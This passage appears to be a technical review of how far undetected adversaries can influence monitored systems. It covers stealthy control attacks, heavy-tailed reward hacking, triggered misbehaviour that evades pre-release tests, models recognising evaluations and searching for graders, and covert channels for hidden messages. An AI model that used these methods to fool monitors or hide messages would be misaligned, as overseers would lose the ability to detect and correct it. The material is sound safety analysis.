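This caps the evidence at ε nats per step on average. Bai and colleagues' Theorem 7 converts ε into a limit on the damage. For a plant with one measured output, let v be the variance of the prediction error under attack, divided by its normal variance. Then v can't exceed the larger solution of

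v = 1 + 2ε + ln v.

The formula comes from comparing two bell curves. If one has v times the variance of the other, their relative entropy is ½(v − 1 − ln v). Any other pattern of errors with the same variance, including one in which successive errors are correlated, has at least as much relative entropy. For ε = 0.01, v is about 1.21, so the variance of the prediction error rises by about 21 percent. When ε is small, the rise is roughly 2√ε, so the attacker has to quadruple ε to double it. The rise grows in proportion to ε when ε is large.

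Bai and colleagues proved that an attack can reach the limit in plants where suitable commands can produce any sequence of measurements. Knowing the plant's true state doesn't let an attacker exceed the limit. In other plants, attackers may be unable to reach it.

Setting ε to zero gives v = 1, so a perfectly stealthy attacker causes no degradation (Corollary 9). This result depends on measuring damage by the variance of the prediction errors. The controller can compute those errors from its own data, so if the distribution of the recorded data is unchanged, so is the variance of the errors.

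Because ε is a budget per step, the controller can eventually find the attack. At 0.01 nats per step, the best detector needs roughly 1,200 measurements to be right 99 percent of the time, or about two minutes at ten measurements a second. Khazraei and Pajic (2022), in *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, therefore use the stricter definition of stealth, which an attacker can meet by staying within a fixed total budget. With 0.02 nats spread over 10,000 steps, the attacker can raise the error variance by only about 0.3 percent.

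But Khazraei and Pajic also found that an attacker can push the state of some plants arbitrarily far from safety while staying undetected under the stricter definition. These plants are unstable without their controller, as some aircraft are, and the attacker falsifies the measurements instead of the commands. The record then no longer shows the plant's true state, so the limits on recorded outcomes don't apply to the true state.

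### When one outcome can be enormous

Everything so far has relied on a known range for the outcome. The Donsker–Varadhan bound does without one. For any outcome f and any number c above zero,

E_Q(f) − E_P(f) ≤ (1/c) · [ln E_P(e^(c(f − E_P(f)))) + D(Q‖P)].

To derive the bound, let g = c(f − E_P(f)). The average of e^g under P equals the average of e^g · P/Q under Q. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithm, so ln E_P(e^g) is at least E_Q(g) − D(Q‖P). Rearranging and dividing by c gives the bound, and the best c makes it as tight as possible. Gourgoulias and colleagues show that for small enough budgets, some adversary reaches this bound exactly by multiplying the probability of each record by a factor proportional to e^(cf).

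The term with the exponential depends only on the baseline. It stays small if extreme outcomes are rare enough under honest operation. An outcome is *sub-Gaussian* if the logarithm in the bound is at most c²σ²/2 for every c, which roughly means that extremes are no more common than in a bell curve with variance σ². The best choice of c then gives

shift ≤ σ√(2D).

For a sum of n memoryless outcomes between 0 and 1, σ² is at most n/4, and the formula again becomes √(nδ/2). This formula is correct for outcomes with a fixed range, although Gourgoulias and colleagues print a bound twice as large.

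A rare disaster shows how little the range can help. Suppose an event that costs a billion dollars has a one-in-a-million chance at each step, and an adversary raises the chance to one in 100,000. The relative entropy is

10⁻⁵ · ln 10 + (1 − 10⁻⁵) · ln[(1 − 10⁻⁵)/(1 − 10⁻⁶)],

or about 0.000014 nats per step. The expected cost rises by $9,000 per step, from $1,000 to $10,000. On an evenly balanced yes/no decision, the same 0.000014 nats would buy a shift of only about a quarter of a percentage point.

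A total budget of 0.02 nats lasts for about 1,400 such steps, over which the adversary adds about $13 million to the expected cost. With a probability of more than 98 percent, the event never happens during those steps, and the record looks like an honest one. The square-root bound still holds, but with a step-unit of a billion dollars it allows a total shift of almost $4 billion. The variance-based approximation is too low. It gives about $5,300 per step, compared with an actual shift of about $9,000, because it is accurate only for changes that are small relative to the baseline probability.

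### Heavy tails in training

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is an early statement of the problem for language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's judgments to score replies. Training then raises a language model's expected score, with a penalty for relative entropy from the original model. Developers hope that staying close to the original will limit the harm from scoring errors. This setting needs no adversary, but the mathematics is the same, with the original model as the baseline and the score as the outcome.

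An outcome is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds a level t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa and colleagues proved that relative entropy then puts no limit on the expected score. For any target and any budget above zero, some altered distribution reaches the target within the budget. One way is to raise the chance of a score above t to a/t. This adds at least about a to the average, and its cost is about

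(a/t) · ln[(a/t)/P(score > t)],

which tends to zero as t grows. Suppose the original model exceeds t with a probability of 1/t³. An increase of 100 in the average costs about 0.003 nats if it comes from scores above a million, and about 0.0000045 nats if it comes from scores above a billion. With a light-tailed score, by contrast, a limited budget allows only a limited shift, which vanishes as the budget does.

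The effect on quality depends on whether high scores come from better replies or from errors in the scoring. Kwa and colleagues treat the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high score while its replies are no better than the original model's. If both are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty improves the replies without limit.

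They then tested two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, on tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case with random text. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1 percent of replies would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Real scores also have a maximum, so in practice the theorem is a warning about very large ranges rather than infinite ones. The theorem proves only that bad distributions exist. Ordinary training might never find them, but an adversary that can produce the rare outcome on purpose doesn't depend on training to find it.

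*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the earlier assumption that the error is independent of quality. It finds that the effect of optimization depends on how the two are linked as well as on how heavy the tails are. In one of its examples, a lighter-tailed error makes quality fall faster under optimization. According to the summary of results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), pushing the score higher first becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier, and in the worst case expected quality falls without limit.

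One remedy is to cap the score, which restores a known range, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can also distort the goal. For example, a trading program whose reward is clipped has no incentive to avoid huge losses. A developer who instead limits the size of each loan caps the actual loss.

Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces relative entropy with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that penalize large ratios of Q to P more severely. Making the billion-dollar event ten times as likely raises the order-2 Rényi divergence nearly six times as much as it raises relative entropy, and making it a hundred times as likely raises it 27 times as much. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the expected score finite for tails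 that fall like e^(−t^θ), even when θ is below 1, which makes the tail heavy. The guarantee doesn't extend to tails as heavy as 1/t³, and because of its constants, the bound doesn't shrink to zero as the divergence limit shrinks.

The experiments trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores made heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. A stronger reward model, not used in training, rated the results. Under the relative-entropy penalty, these ratings rose and then collapsed as the trained model moved away from the original, whereas under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10 they typically rose and then leveled off. The same difference appeared in a test where the extreme scores came from real weaknesses in a reward model.

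To stay hidden, an adversary only has to keep total variation small, and it can do that while making a very rare event many times more likely. Monitoring can't impose a stricter penalty on the adversary, although someone training a model can choose one.

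## Influence on what the monitor does not see

### One record, two worlds

The limits on an undetected adversary's influence do not cover harm that nobody could compute from the monitor's record. For example, if the monitor sees only loan approvals and refusals, the limits do not cover defaults.

Suppose the safer half of the bank's applicants would default on 2 percent of their loans and the riskier half on 10 percent. Out of 10,000 applicants, an honest screening model approves the safer 5,000, and about 100 default. An adversary that approves the riskier 5,000 makes the same number of loans, but about 500 default. If applicants arrive in random order, the two records of approvals and denials have the same distribution, so TV is zero.

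Let h be the harm, between 0 and B, and let P and Q now describe the harm and the record r together. The shift in expected harm has two parts:

E_Q(h) − E_P(h) = Σ [Q(r) − P(r)] · E_P(h | r) + Σ Q(r) · [E_Q(h | r) − E_P(h | r)].

Both sums run over all possible records. The first is the harm that comes with a change in the record, and it is at most B · TV. The second is the change in harm among cases with the same record, which no test on the record can limit. For the bank, the first sum is zero and the second is 400 defaults. The monitor can shrink the second sum by recording something correlated with the harm, such as each applicant's credit score. Recording the defaults themselves would also work, but they may not happen until a year after the loan.

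### False readings

The gap is widest when the adversary writes the record that the monitor checks. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies adversaries that falsify what an AI agent observes, much as a burglar might replay harmless footage on a security feed. The agent under attack, called the victim, is also the monitor. It compares its observations and actions with those of ordinary operation, but it gets no independent reading of its reward.

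In the simplest example, the victim starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. It observes the state, chooses one of two actions and earns a reward that depends on the action and the true state. Without an attack, the expected reward is 1. An adversary that always reports the wrong state cuts it to 0, but the victim then observes the first state in two-thirds of rounds instead of one-third. This change gives a monitor 0.23 nats of evidence per round, and after 21 rounds the best monitor is right about whether there is an attack 94 percent of the time.

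To stay perfectly hidden, the adversary has to lie equally often about each of the two states. The first state occurs in a third of all rounds, and the adversary lies in every one of them. The second state occurs in the other two thirds, and the adversary lies in half of them. The victim therefore observes each state exactly as often as it would without the lies.

| Attack | Lies in first state | Lies in second state | Victim observes first state | Expected reward |
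|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | never | 1/3 of rounds | 1 |
| Unconstrained | always | always | 2/3 of rounds | 0 |
| Perfectly hidden | always | half the time | 1/3 of rounds | 1/6 |

These rewards determine how much damage each lie does to the victim. If a lie does damage x in the first state and y in the second, then always lying does x/3 + 2y/3 = 1, and the balanced lies do x/3 + y/3 = 5/6. So x is 2 and y is 1/2. For perfect stealth, the adversary gives up only some of the less harmful lies, which reduces the damage by a sixth. If every lie did damage 1, stealth would reduce the damage by a third.

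The attack depends on chance in the environment. If the victim always started in the first state, a single lie would expose the adversary. In an earlier version of the paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues proved that a perfect attack is impossible in some environments.

In the control-system theorem of Bai and colleagues, a perfectly stealthy attack can do no damage because they measured damage by prediction errors, which the controller can compute from its own record. Here the damage is lost reward, which depends on the true state. The victim's record never includes that state, so perfect stealth does not rule out damage.

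### Four simulated machines and ten people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the idea on four standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and making a two-legged or a one-legged robot run. For the perfect attack, they showed the victim a mirror image of the true starting position, which is as likely as the original in these tasks. From then on, a second simulation took the victim's actions and computed what would have followed from the false start. The victim saw a coherent episode that obeyed the laws of physics, while the real machine moved differently.

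They also trained attacks by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for observations that the simulated physics would not predict. For comparison, they ran a conventional attack that distorts observations to do as much damage as possible, without regard to stealth. An automatic detector, set to flag about 3 percent of ordinary episodes, watched all of them. The table gives the victim's average score, with the share of episodes flagged in brackets:

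| Task | No attack | Perfect attack | Trained stealthy attack | Conventional attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 (3.2%) | 30 (3.1%) | 11 (3.7%) | 9 (100%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,205 (3.0%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,387 (100%) |
| Two-legged robot | 2,595 (3.1%) | 6 (2.9%) | −241 (0%) | −1,644 (100%) |
| One-legged robot | 958 (2.8%) | 679 (3.1%) | −261 (1.6%) | −762 (95.6%) |

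The perfect attack ruined the victim's performance in three tasks but cut the one-legged robot's score by less than a third. The trained attack did more damage there and also evaded the detector, but it is still statistically detectable. On the two-legged robot, the detector flagged none of the attacked episodes, compared with 3.1 percent of ordinary ones. A monitor that also looked for episodes with unusually few anomalies might have caught the attack.

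The human study had ten participants, all graduate-level students who didn't know its purpose. Each watched a video of the pendulum and the cart working normally, then judged whether each of 42 short clips showed the same system. They called 81 percent of the clips with the conventional attack suspicious, compared with 32 percent of those with the trained stealthy attack and 34 percent of ordinary clips, so they couldn't tell the stealthy attack from normal operation. The study was small enough to miss a difference of ten percentage points, and some clips lasted only ten frames. An operator with training and more time might do better against this stealthy attack, but training doesn't help against a perfect one.

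A little independent information can expose even a perfectly hidden adversary. Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend observation channels that an adversary can't tamper with. Suppose the victim in the two-state example gets a reliable reading of the true state in one random round out of a hundred. The perfectly hidden adversary lies in two rounds out of three, so it has about a 50% chance of being exposed within 104 rounds.

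### Conditions that tests rarely include

Harm can also be missing from the record because it hasn't happened yet. Before release, an evaluator can only sample the conditions that a model will meet in use, and the model may misbehave only under a condition that the tests rarely include. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calls inputs that meet such a condition *triggers*, and asks how well an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can estimate the risk in use. Let

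- a be the largest share of test inputs that are triggers,
- b be the smallest share of inputs in use that are triggers,
- L be the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and
- n be the number of tests.

On all other inputs, the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one. Srivastava's first theorem is about an evaluator who draws test inputs at random. For at least one of the two models, the average error of any risk estimate is at least

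(bL/4) · (1 − a)ⁿ.

The proof has three steps.

1. In a single test, the two models can differ only on a trigger, so TV between their outputs is at most a.
2. With probability at least (1 − a)ⁿ, no trigger comes up in n independent tests, and the models then produce the same record. TV over the whole record is therefore at most 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.
3. The two risks in use are at least bL apart. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least bL/2, and even the best evaluator picks the wrong side with probability ½ − ½ TV.

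Suppose a bank's assistant reveals other customers' data whenever a request is in Welsh. Only one test request in 1,000 is in Welsh, but after a launch in Wales it will be one in five. The unsafe assistant will then leak data in 20 percent of its conversations, and a safe one in none. With 160 tests, there is an 85 percent chance that no request is in Welsh. The formula puts the evaluator's minimum error at 4.3 percentage points, but the true minimum is at least twice that. An evaluator with no information can do no better than guess a leak rate of 10 percent, which is off by ten points whether the assistant is safe or unsafe, yet the formula gives a minimum error of only five points in that case.

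An evaluator needs 1,000 tests on average to reach the first Welsh request. Srivastava calculates that, at this trigger rate, 2,996 tests give a 95 percent chance of at least one such request, and 4,606 give a 99 percent chance. After 3,000 clean tests, the evaluator can be fairly sure that such triggers make up less than about one in 1,000 test inputs (a), but they could still make up most of the inputs in use (b).

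### How far the theorems reach

An evaluator who thinks of Welsh can test it with one request. Srivastava's second theorem therefore covers evaluators who choose their own inputs and adapt to the answers. It scatters triggers at random, so that each input is a trigger with probability a. No strategy then finds one in n attempts with a probability above na, and the error is at least

(aL/4) · (1 − na).

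This bound is much weaker. Randomly scattered triggers appear, on average, as rarely in use as in testing, so when *a* is one in 1,000, the bound is at most 0.025 percentage points.

Against such an evaluator, only someone who knows the trigger can create a large gap between testing and use. In the third theorem, an input is a trigger if its two halves match under a secret function, like a username and its password. Someone who knows the secret can make every input a trigger during use, while an evaluator with realistic computing power has almost no chance of finding one. Srivastava notes that the result fails if the evaluator can compute the secret function, because it can then make matching pairs.

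In the fourth theorem, the evaluator can look inside the model with a probe, a test that reads whether the trigger condition is active. If the probe is right 90 percent of the time, both when the condition is active and when it isn't, about 62,000 samples from testing and as many from use are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Most of the advantage comes from the samples of real use rather than from the probe. An evaluator who can score the model's outputs on such samples needs only about 740 of them and no probe. A probe is more useful where nobody can recognize the harm from the output.

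All four results assume that the unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one away from its triggers. A trained model might also leak a little data in Irish, which would give the evaluator more chances to notice. Srivastava also assumes that misbehavior on a trigger is unmistakable. The first bound doesn't need this assumption, because the assumption only helps the evaluator. If the misbehavior were only a slight bias, finding a single trigger would provide very little evidence that the model is unsafe.

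The theorems concern predictions made before release. A monitor that keeps watching after release has a much better chance of detecting the adversary's influence. If the bank checks 1 percent of the Welsh-speaking assistant's conversations, it finds the first leak after about 500 conversations on average. By then the assistant has leaked data about 100 times, and the bank may not be able to repair the damage.

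### When the condition is the test itself

*Evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognize tests, gives a model a ready-made trigger, because the model can behave well whenever it believes it is being tested. In Srivastava's terms, a is now the share of tests that the model mistakes for real use, and b is the share of real use that it recognizes as real.

Models now commonly recognize when they are being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 80 percent of evaluations, compared with 72 percent for the model before it. It disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent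 of cases.

Even at these rates, enough tests would probably catch a model that misbehaves every time it fails to recognize a test. If it overlooks 20 percent of tests, independently of one another, 14 tests give a 95 percent chance of catching it at least once. If it overlooks 4 percent, 74 tests are enough. But if it overlooks 4 percent and misbehaves in only one in a hundred of those, the same chance requires about 7,500 tests. The tests it overlooks may also be mostly easy, harmless ones, in which it would not misbehave anyway.

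The 96 percent figure is also hard to interpret unless we know how often the model suspects a test in real use. If it does so just as often, its suspicion can't distinguish tests from real use, and b is small. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would then behave well in almost all real use too.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increases its covert harmful behavior, and injecting awareness reduces it. Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, also describes models that search for the grading script during a test and reason about what the grader will reward.

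Reading a model's written reasoning reveals that the model is aware of being tested only if the model writes this down. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a Mythos model whose behavior reflected such awareness even though its reasoning didn't mention it. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals, for example to steer the internal state during an alignment test. Steering helps if it leaves the model unable to tell tests from real use. The share of tests it mistakes for real use, a, is then close to b, and ordinary sampling works again.

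### What an evaluator can tell apart

More tests don't help an evaluator who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory of evaluation on this point. It describes an agent by its *partition*, which sorts all possible inputs into cells, each containing inputs the agent can't tell apart. Its one axiom is that an agent's response depends only on which cell the input is in. An evaluator must therefore give the same verdict on two answers it can't distinguish.

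Suppose an evaluator can tell large loan applications from small ones, but not forged documents from genuine ones. A model that can spot forgeries can respond as if it couldn't, and the evaluator can't notice. But a model that can't tell large applications from small ones must respond to both in the same way, so it fails as soon as the evaluator tries one of each. Mahran proves both results in general, provided every input has an acceptable answer. Passing therefore shows that a model can draw every distinction the evaluator draws, but not that it can't draw others.

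In Mahran's *echo test*, the evaluator sends the model an input and accepts any reply that it can't distinguish from that input. Within the theory, no test that the evaluator can grade reveals more about which inputs the model can tell apart. But when used to look for models that hide abilities, the echo test fails every model that is honestly weaker than the evaluator and passes every model that pretends to be only the evaluator's equal. Mahran concludes that anyone who argues from behavior alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability must assume that the model isn't hiding it.

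These results assume that an agent's partition is fixed, that the agent carries no memory from one test to the next, and that any random seed counts as part of the input. They also assume that a model hiding an ability knows exactly which inputs the evaluator confuses and never makes a mistake. The guarantee that a weaker model gets caught requires the evaluator to try every input, which is infeasible for text. The result about hiding an ability holds up better in practice than the result about catching a weaker model.

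The most serious objection is that something other than partitions may limit real evaluators. As Mahran acknowledges, a language model that can copy its input word for word can tell any two inputs apart, so its partition is as fine as possible. If the evaluator and the model under test can both do this, there is no difference between them under the theory. Yet such evaluators still fail. The monitors in Xu's experiment could certainly distinguish "O+" from a street address, but most of them let the leak through. Mahran replies that telling inputs apart is necessary but not sufficient for judging them. The bound still holds, but it may be far above what any actual evaluator achieves.

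A partition also treats any two possibilities as either fully distinguishable or not distinguishable at all, when the difference can depend on how many decisions the monitor sees. A monitor can't distinguish a 52 percent approval rate from a 50 percent one after a single decision, but it can after 10,000.

### When another monitor helps

Mahran's rule for adding monitors is useful despite these problems. A set of monitors fails to distinguish two cases only if every monitor in it fails to, so a new monitor helps only if it distinguishes a pair that none of the others can. A second copy of the same model adds nothing, but a weaker model that misses different cases may add a lot. Mahran also proves that a model that controls one channel, such as its written reasoning, can hide the difference between two cases only if the channels it can't influence fail to distinguish them. *Loss of Oversight*,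 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines several candidates for such channels as sources of evidence: behavior, written reasoning, internal activations, memory and training for honesty.

Mahran's result requires the evaluator to check the channels against one another. Suppose loan applicants fall into four groups of equal size, divided by income (high or low) and region (north or south). An honest screening model approves half of each group, while an adversary approves 60 percent of high-income applicants from the north and low-income applicants from the south, and 40 percent of the other two groups. One monitor sees each applicant's income and the decision, and another sees the region and the decision. Both see a 50 percent approval rate in every group they can distinguish, so neither gets any evidence of the adversary, however long it watches.

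The monitors learn nothing from each other by exchanging only verdicts, but matching their records applicant by applicant gives them about 0.02 nats of evidence per decision. After 350 decisions they have about 7 nats on average, enough to make them consider a tilt slightly more likely than not even if they first put the odds at a thousand to one against it. A new monitor helps exactly when its record adds evidence, measured by relative entropy, to the records the others already hold. It may add a lot even if its record contains no evidence on its own.

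## Hidden messages in noise: the square-root law

An adversary sending a hidden message has to change the record enough for a receiver to read it, but not enough for the monitor to notice. Engineers have worked out how long such a message can be in radio communication, where background noise hides the signal.

### A sender who is normally silent

*Covert communication* means sending a message over a noisy channel so that a monitor can't tell whether anyone is sending. The sender is normally silent, so the channel usually carries only noise. The sender and receiver share a key, and the monitor knows everything else about their method. *Covert capacity* is the most information they can send reliably within the detection budget.

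In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) gave the first proof of how covert capacity grows for radio. The receiver and the monitor each get the sender's symbols with bell-curve (Gaussian) noise added. Under the *square-root law* they proved, the sender can use n symbols to transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while even the best monitor does little better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases either the monitor will almost certainly detect the transmission or the receiver won't be able to decode it reliably, however long a secret key the sender and receiver share.

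*Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains the law in terms of power. If a monitor adds up the power of n symbols of pure noise, the total varies randomly by an amount proportional to √n. To stay hidden, the sender must keep the total power of the signal within that variation. A weak signal carries information in proportion to its power, so the length of the hidden message also grows as √n. In the 2012 proof, a monitor that only measures power, and knows nothing about the code, catches any sender who exceeds this limit.

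For example, suppose a sender transmits a million symbols through noise with an average power of 1 per symbol, under a budget of δ = 0.02 nats, which keeps every monitor's balanced accuracy at or below 55 percent. The total noise power averages 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. The sender can add about 283 in total signal power, a fifth of a standard deviation. If the receiver gets the same noisy symbols as the monitor, it can extract about 141 nats, or 204 bits, which is enough for a 128-bit encryption key or about 25 characters of text.

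Sending a message ten times as long in the same million symbols would leave a hundred times as much evidence, 2 nats, and the best monitor would be right 84 percent of the time. To send that message within the original evidence budget, the sender needs 100 million symbols. Adding a second million symbols raises the message length by only about 84 bits, from 204, because the evidence from all two million symbols counts against the same budget.

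The key in the first proof was an entire secret codebook, which the sender could use only once. Bash and colleagues also described a scheme with a public codebook and one secret bit per symbol, so hiding a message of at most a few hundred bits in a million symbols takes a million bits of key. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) reports that later work reduced the key to a length proportional to √n, and eliminated it for cases where the receiver has a clearer channel than the monitor. If both see exactly the same symbols, some key is necessary, because without one the monitor could decode the message just as the receiver does.

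### Outputs that silence never produces

*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) extended the law to a broad class of channels and calculated its constants. In its model, the monitor sees the same outputs as the receiver, noise affects each symbol independently, and one input symbol stands for silence. Covert capacity then depends on how the channel's outputs for silence compare with its outputs for the other symbols.

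If a symbol can produce an output that silence never produces, using it at all makes the relative entropy infinite, so the sender has to avoid it. On some channels, this rules out every symbol except silence. An erasure channel, for example, either delivers a symbol intact or loses it. If silence is a string of 0s, the receiver can't read a message unless some 1s arrive, but the monitor sees them too, and a single 1 exposes the sender.

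*Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) showed that covert communication is impossible if the noise always stays within a fixed range and is equally likely to take any value in it, because any signal would sometimes push the output out of that range.

These results assume that the monitor sees the same outputs as the receiver. If the receiver, but not the monitor, can see outputs that never occur when the sender is silent, the sender can transmit more hidden information than the square-root law allows.

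### Silence that no mixture can imitate

On a binary symmetric channel, noise flips each symbol with probability p. If silence is a string of 0s, a share p of the outputs are 1s. Any 1s that the sender adds raise that share (as long as p is below one half), and the sender has no other symbol with which to bring it back down. On channels like this one, where no mixture of the other symbols reproduces the outputs of silence, Wang and colleagues proved that covert capacity grows as

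L√(nδ),

where L is a constant that depends on the channel. To derive it, let P be the distribution of an output when the sender is silent, S its distribution when the sender uses an active symbol, and μ the share of active symbols.

1. The monitor doesn't know where the active symbols are, so each output it sees has the distribution Q = (1 − μ)P + μS.
2. For small μ, the relative entropy D(Q‖P) is about μ²χ²/2 per symbol, where χ² is the sum of (S − P)²/P over all possible outputs. It has no term proportional to μ because relative entropy reaches its minimum of zero at μ = 0, and the curve is flat there.
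3. The whole record contains nμ²χ²/2 nats of evidence. Setting this equal to δ gives μ = √(2δ/(nχ²)). As n grows, the share of active symbols falls as 1/√n and their number, nμ, rises as √n.
4. The receiver gets about D(S‖P) nats from each active symbol, so the information per symbol is about μD(S‖P), which is proportional to μ itself.
5. Over n symbols, the information comes to nμD(S‖P), which equals L√(nδ) with L = D(S‖P)/√(χ²/2).

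The square root arises because halving the share of active symbols halves the information sent but cuts the evidence to a quarter. If the channel offers several active symbols, the sender chooses the mix with the largest L. No other code can do better in the long run, because making the outputs depend on one another only adds evidence, and changing the mix of symbols over time doesn't add information.

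For the binary symmetric channel, Wang and colleagues found that L is highest, at about 0.94, when p is 0.083. The table applies their formula to a million symbols with a budget of 0.02 nats:

| Share of symbols flipped | 1s the sender can use | Hidden message (bits) | Capacity with no monitor (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 63 | 989,000 |
| 1% | 20 | 132 | 919,000 |
| 8.3% | 66 | 191 | 587,000 |
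| 30% | 229 | 112 | 119,000 |
| 40% | 490 | 57 | 29,000 |

On a very noisy channel, the sender can use many 1s, but the receiver learns little from each. On a nearly noiseless channel, each 1 carries a lot of information, but it is also strong evidence of a transmission, because the channel almost never outputs a 1 when the sender is silent. The sender can therefore use so few 1s that the message has to be short, even though the channel's ordinary capacity is close to its maximum.

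With Gaussian noise, L is 1 at every noise level. Louder noise lets the sender use more power, but it also makes the signal harder for the receiver to read, and the two effects cancel. For other kinds of noise added to the signal, Bouette and colleagues proved that L is at most

√(2 Var[ln p(Z)]),

where p(Z) is the probability density of the noise at its actual value Z. Noise hides a signal better the more its own values differ in how likely they are. The bound is 1 for a bell curve, about 1.4 for exponential noise and zero for noise spread evenly over a range.

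A larger alphabet raises L, but the square-root law still holds. Wang and colleagues also analyze a channel with an alphabet of k symbols, in which noise replaces a fixed share of the symbols sent with others picked at random. For 50,000 symbols, roughly the vocabulary size of some language models, their formula gives an L below 8 at every noise level. The hidden message in the example could then be at most about 1,600 bits long.

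These figures hold for very long messages and are too high for shorter ones. *Exact Second-Order Asymptotics for Covert Communication over DMCs with Variational Distance Constraints* (Zhang, Zhou and Li, 2026) gives a correction proportional to the fourth root of n for channels with two input symbols. If the receiver is allowed to fail to decode one message in a hundred, the correction reduces the 191 bits in the table to about 155, ignoring smaller terms.

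Zhang, Zhou and Li also show how much the choice of budget affects the amount a sender can send. A sender who caps total variation directly at 0.1 can send about 25 percent more than one who uses Pinsker's inequality to convert that cap into 0.02 nats of relative entropy. This raises the 191 bits to about 240 before the correction.

### Silence that a mixture can imitate

The limit disappears if some mix of the other symbols produces the same distribution of outputs as silence. Wang and colleagues give the example of a binary symmetric channel with a third symbol for "off", which produces 0 and 1 equally often. A sender who uses the two active symbols equally often produces the same outputs, so the monitor gets no evidence. The sender can then use the channel's full ordinary capacity, and the number of hidden bits grows in proportion to n, even with a budget of zero. With 8.3 percent of symbols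 flipped, a million symbols can carry up to 587,000 hidden bits instead of 191.

A small change to the bank's screening model may be enough to move it from one case to the other. Suppose an honest model approves each applicant with a probability of 50 percent, and a dishonest one can raise this to 60 percent for applicants it chooses. With a budget of 0.02 nats, it can do so for about 100 applicants out of 10,000, and an accomplice who reads the decisions can learn at most about 3 bits. If the model can also lower the probability to 40 percent, it can raise and lower it equally often, so the approval rate stays at 50 percent and each decision still looks like an independent coin toss. The 10,000 decisions can then carry up to 290 bits, and no monitor who sees only approvals and refusals can detect the message.

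ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026), in *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, treat this geometrically. The output distributions that a sender can produce by mixing the symbols other than silence form a region, and linear growth is possible if the distribution for silence lies inside it. When there are only two possible outputs, silence just has to produce a 1 more often than one other symbol and less often than another, for example 50 percent of the time when the others do so 40 and 60 percent of the time. A sender who has three or more symbols, and can choose which of them stands for silence, can always do this by choosing a middle one.

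The condition is harder to meet when there are more possible outputs and easier when there are more input symbols. ZivariFard and colleagues argue that channels that meet it arise naturally when the sender has many more symbols than there are distinct outputs, though they prove this only for certain classes of channel. Earlier work largely treated these channels as exceptional. A second sender can also help, because the two can produce combinations of signals that neither could produce alone.

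### What the monitor doesn't know

The square-root law also assumes that the monitor knows exactly what the record looks like when no message is sent. If the monitor is unsure of the noise level, it has to compare the record with an average over all the levels it considers possible. As ZivariFard and colleagues explain, a sender may be able to imitate that average even if it couldn't imitate the noise at any single level.

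Suppose the noise level stays constant during a message but is equally likely to be anywhere within 1 percent of its usual value. A sender who adds 0.2 percent to the total power shifts this range by a tenth of its width, so total variation is at most 0.1, however long the message lasts. The sender can send about 1,440 bits in a million symbols and 144,000 in 100 million, compared with 204 and 2,040 when the monitor knows the noise level. A sender who wants to be ten times harder to detect has to send ten times more slowly. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) also concludes that a constant rate is possible at a low risk of detection, but that the rate falls to zero as the allowed risk does.

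However, the monitor may be able to learn the noise level. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) describes earlier work in which the monitor also observes many periods when nobody is sending and uses them to estimate the noise, which restores square-root growth.

Sobers and colleagues therefore added a jammer, which transmits noise at a power that changes at random from one period to the next. The jammer doesn't know when the sender is active, but the monitor can no longer use earlier quiet periods to predict the current noise level. The message can then grow in proportion to n, even against the best possible monitor. The jammer need not be an accomplice, and the monitor's own side might have installed it for another purpose.

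Natural variation in signal strength, known as fading, can also help hide a sender's transmission. *Covert Communication in Fading Channels under Channel Uncertainty* (2017) found that the uncertainty about the channel also slows the rate at which the intended receivers can get data.

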